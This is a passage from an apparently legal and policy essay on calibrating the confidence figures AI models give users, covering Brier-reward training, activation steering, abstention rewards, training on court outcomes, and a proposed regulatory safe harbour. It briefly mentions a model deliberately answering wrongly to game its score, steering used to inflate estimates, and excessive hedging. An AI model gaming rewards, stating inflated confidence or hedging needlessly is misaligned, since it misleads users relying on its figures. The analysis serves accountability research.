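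Reinforcement learning is also limited when a model rarely states low confidence, because it can reward only what the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses before such training. The researchers trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Its accuracy was then 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

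To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on examples with targets spread evenly over the whole scale. Across eight mathematics tests, this reduced the calibration error left by the Brier reward from 0.145 to 0.086, and accuracy rose slightly. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes a different addition to the Brier reward, which also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

### Adjusting the activations

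Miao and Ungar corrected a model's stated confidence without retraining it. They asked the model how confident it was on the same questions under 11 prompts, ranging from cautious to confident. For each question, they took the model's average activations when it stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Averaging these differences over many questions gave a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes raises its stated confidence, and subtracting one lowers it. On mathematics questions, Mistral's average stated confidence was 23% with a large multiple subtracted and 99% with a large multiple added.

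To calibrate the model, the researchers use their accuracy probe to predict how likely the model is to answer a new question correctly, then look up the size of push that usually makes it state that figure as its confidence. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results compare accuracy with the average of 50 stated confidence figures per question, while a user would see only one. The model also has to state its confidence in a separate pass, because pushing it while it solved the problem made its answers worse.

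If the experiment's technique can raise or lower a model's stated confidence without changing its answers, a company could use it to make every estimate more encouraging. Records of the settings the company chose would then be good evidence that this was a design choice.

### Rewards that make declining worthwhile

Training can also teach a model when not to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the required confidence t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

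In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on randomly chosen values of t, but it declined to answer about equally often whatever value the prompt specified. They had more success when the model stated a confidence and software then compared it with t. If the values of t that users require are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging the rescaled rewards over those values gives y − (q − y)², the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

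*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier failure to the same division by the standard deviation that distorts forecasts. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, answering wrongly five times and declining five times. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 50% and 9 points when t is 90%. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for wrong answers and +1 for declining in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

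He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high values of t, so that a few huge penalties would not dominate the training. Their 4-billion-parameter model then responded to the instructions. As t rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still about 9 percentage points below the 90% accuracy a user would have asked for.

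### Unfamiliar kinds of question

Most of these methods work less well on questions unlike those in the training data. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six other sets of questions. Its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before any reinforcement learning and 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The Brier penalty helped a good deal, but an average error of 21 points is almost as large as the tenant's 23. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

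Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, so some of the training carried over. But the model was right only 6% of the time, which suggests that it still stated about 50% confidence on average. On a newer version of SimpleQA, the model from He and colleagues fell short of the user's target by 38 points on average, barely better than the 39 points for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also trained on mathematics but got better results on general questions. On those questions, extra fine-tuning after training with the Brier reward reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.18.

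A company that trained its assistant on trivia and mathematics therefore can't assume that the assistant's stated confidence is accurate on tenancy law. Training it on tenancy law as well might help, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Which charge each kind of training answers

These methods aim at different kinds of match, and each helps with a different legal charge:

| What training makes match | Charge it helps to answer | How the assistant can still fail |
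|---|---|---|
| Stated odds and outcomes | The figure was false | The odds are right across all subjects together but too high for deposits |
| Stated and internal confidence | The company's assistant gave an opinion that was not held | The internal confidence is itself too high |
| Stated odds and outcomes within each subject | The figure had no reasonable basis | Nobody tested it in time, or the test cases differ from users' cases |

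An assistant's stated confidence can pass the test for faithfulness and fail the test for truth, or the reverse, as in the earlier example of the legal deadlines.

A figure can also be true and faithful but lack a reasonable basis. Suppose an assistant tells each of 1,000 tenants that they have a 62% chance of winning their deposit dispute. Its internal confidence is 62% and 620 of the tenants win, but the company that made it never tested it on deposit disputes. Training the assistant on a subject makes it more likely to test well on that subject, but the company still needs the test result.

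If a company has to choose between faithfulness and matching stated confidence to outcomes, it should match outcomes within each subject. The tenant needs that match, and it protects the company against the most serious charge. Faithfulness is a weaker defence, because a sincere but inflated figure can still be false or baseless. Steering can provide both kinds of match when the accuracy probe is reliable, since researchers fit the probe to actual results. If they fitted the probe to mathematics and applied it to law, steering might only make the assistant repeat an internal error more faithfully.

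### Why lawsuits and rashes are hard to train on

All these methods need to know what turned out to be right. For lawsuits and rashes, companies seldom find out.

Events are in one respect easier to train on than answers, because a model can deliberately answer a question wrongly to improve its score but ordinarily can't make a tenant lose a case. A developer can therefore use the Brier penalty alone, with y as the outcome of the case. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a forecasting agent this way. The agent searches for evidence about a future event, states a probability and receives the penalty once the outcome is known. Over eight days of training, its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score instead and keeps stated probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

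These experiments suggest that a company could train an assistant on the outcomes of lawsuits if it had enough of them. But each lawsuit has only one outcome, which may be misleading. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. Suppose a tenant with a weak case wins because his landlord fails to turn up. Training then reinforces whatever reasons the model gave for optimism, even if they had nothing to do with the result. With thousands of cases, such accidents should largely average out.

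People who report their outcomes are not typical, and collecting more data would not correct for that. Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 tenants that they each have an 85% chance of winning, and 620 of them win. If 30% of the winners but only 10% of the losers report back, the company hears of 186 wins and 38 losses. That is an apparent success rate of 83%, so the company would conclude that its 85% estimate was almost exactly right. If instead 10% of the winners and 30% of the losers report back, the company hears of 62 wins and 114 losses, an apparent rate of 35%. Training on either set of reports would teach the assistant the wrong odds.

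The assistant's answers also affect which claims are pursued to an outcome. Tenants who are told they have a 20% chance often drop their claims, so the company rarely learns whether its low estimates were too low.

### Court records, base rates and ranges

Court records avoid the problem of voluntary reports, because a court records a ruling whether or not anyone is pleased with it. A developer could have the model estimate the odds in old cases, withholding the rulings as a tester would, and then train it with a Brier penalty. The tenant's original claim form would be a better input than the judgment, because the judge writes the judgment after hearing both sides and deciding which facts matter. As in testing, the rulings should be newer than the model's main training data.

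These records leave out settlements, so the assistant should add "if your case goes to a ruling" when it states the odds. For rashes, the closest equivalent would be medical records that include both the patient's first description and a later diagnosis, but these cover only people who sought care.

An assistant can also report a base rate and its source, such as "Tenants won 62% of the deposit cases that your county court decided last year. I can't tell how your photographs change that." The figure describes past cases, so the company can check it before the assistant repeats it. The tenant can also see what the figure leaves out. A true base rate can still mislead if the assistant ignores something the tenant has told it, such as the holes in his walls.

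A range such as "between 50% and 75%" shows that the estimate is rough. An enforcer can still test it by checking whether between 50% and 75% of the many tenants given that range won their cases. In the earlier example with the $1,000 offer, the tenant should sue only if his chance of winning is above 65%. The range includes figures above and below 65%, so he learns that the estimate doesn't settle his decision. A range of 10% to 90% would almost never be false, but he would learn very little from it.

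The assistant can also decline to give odds and explain what the result will depend on. Training can teach it to do this selectively. On competition mathematics, the model from He and colleagues at first withheld many wrong answers and very few right ones as the required confidence rose. With lawsuits, the model is choosing whether to give odds, not whether to give a definite answer. An accurate estimate of 50% is still useful to a tenant, so a company should train its assistant to decline when it has no good basis for choosing between 50% and 80%, not merely because the outcome is uncertain.

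### Whether liability would silence assistants

A reasonable objection to liability is that companies could respond by removing all numbers, or by hedging every answer so heavily that nobody could rely on it. A tenant who loses after hearing that he had an inflated 85% chance of winning has an obvious grievance, but one who hears "it could go either way" and accepts a poor offer may never learn that he had a strong case. Companies will therefore receive more complaints about overconfidence than about excessive caution.

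Replacing percentages with words would not remove liability, since "very likely" can be false too. Words also carry less information, so users would lose some useful detail and an enforcer would have more trouble proving an error. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to express confidence as low, medium or high, it scored 0.80 at separating right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, compared with 0.86 using percentages in steps of one point.

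Hedging can cost users more than overconfidence. Suppose the tenant lives in the state where 90% of tenants win. With the same deposit, offer and costs as before, suing is worth $1,500 to him on average. If the assistant says his chances are about even, suing appears to be worth $700, so he takes the $1,000 offer and gives up $500. The earlier tenant, who sued because he was told his chance was 85% when it was 62%, lost $60 on average. An enforcer who cares about consumers should therefore pursue assistants that are consistently too pessimistic as well as those that are too optimistic.

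Removing the number may be an improvement for questions that nobody has tested, since a tenant loses little when an assistant stops giving him an unsupported figure. Tenants would lose more if a company removed odds that are accurate, or could easily become accurate, because testing costs more than the company expects to gain. Those who can't afford a lawyer would suffer most.

A safe harbour could reduce this loss. An enforcer would promise not to act over a confidence figure if the company had tested the assistant on representative cases in that subject before release, and if its figures were within, say, five percentage points of the actual outcomes. Testing a stated confidence of 85% to that precision takes about 200 cases. The company would have to say what the test covered and repeat it after each major update. It would lose the protection if it learned that the figures were wrong in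 real use and did nothing.

The main benefit of a safe harbour would be to reward testing, which can otherwise produce evidence against the company. The safe harbour could also give a company that finds a gap between stated confidence and accuracy a short period to correct or withdraw the figures.

The test would need protection against abuse. A company could train its assistant on the test cases, choose unusually easy disputes, or word every case so neutrally that flattery never appears. A regulator could prevent much of this by keeping its own private set of recent cases, including versions in which the tenant sounds hopeful or gloomy. A shared set would also help small companies that can't afford to collect court records themselves.

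If only the FTC promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could, so states would have to adopt similar rules before companies could rely on the safe harbour. A safe harbour also would not help with subjects that have too few reliable outcomes to check a model's stated confidence against. For example, no company could yet qualify for a confidence figure about rashes that doctors never examined.
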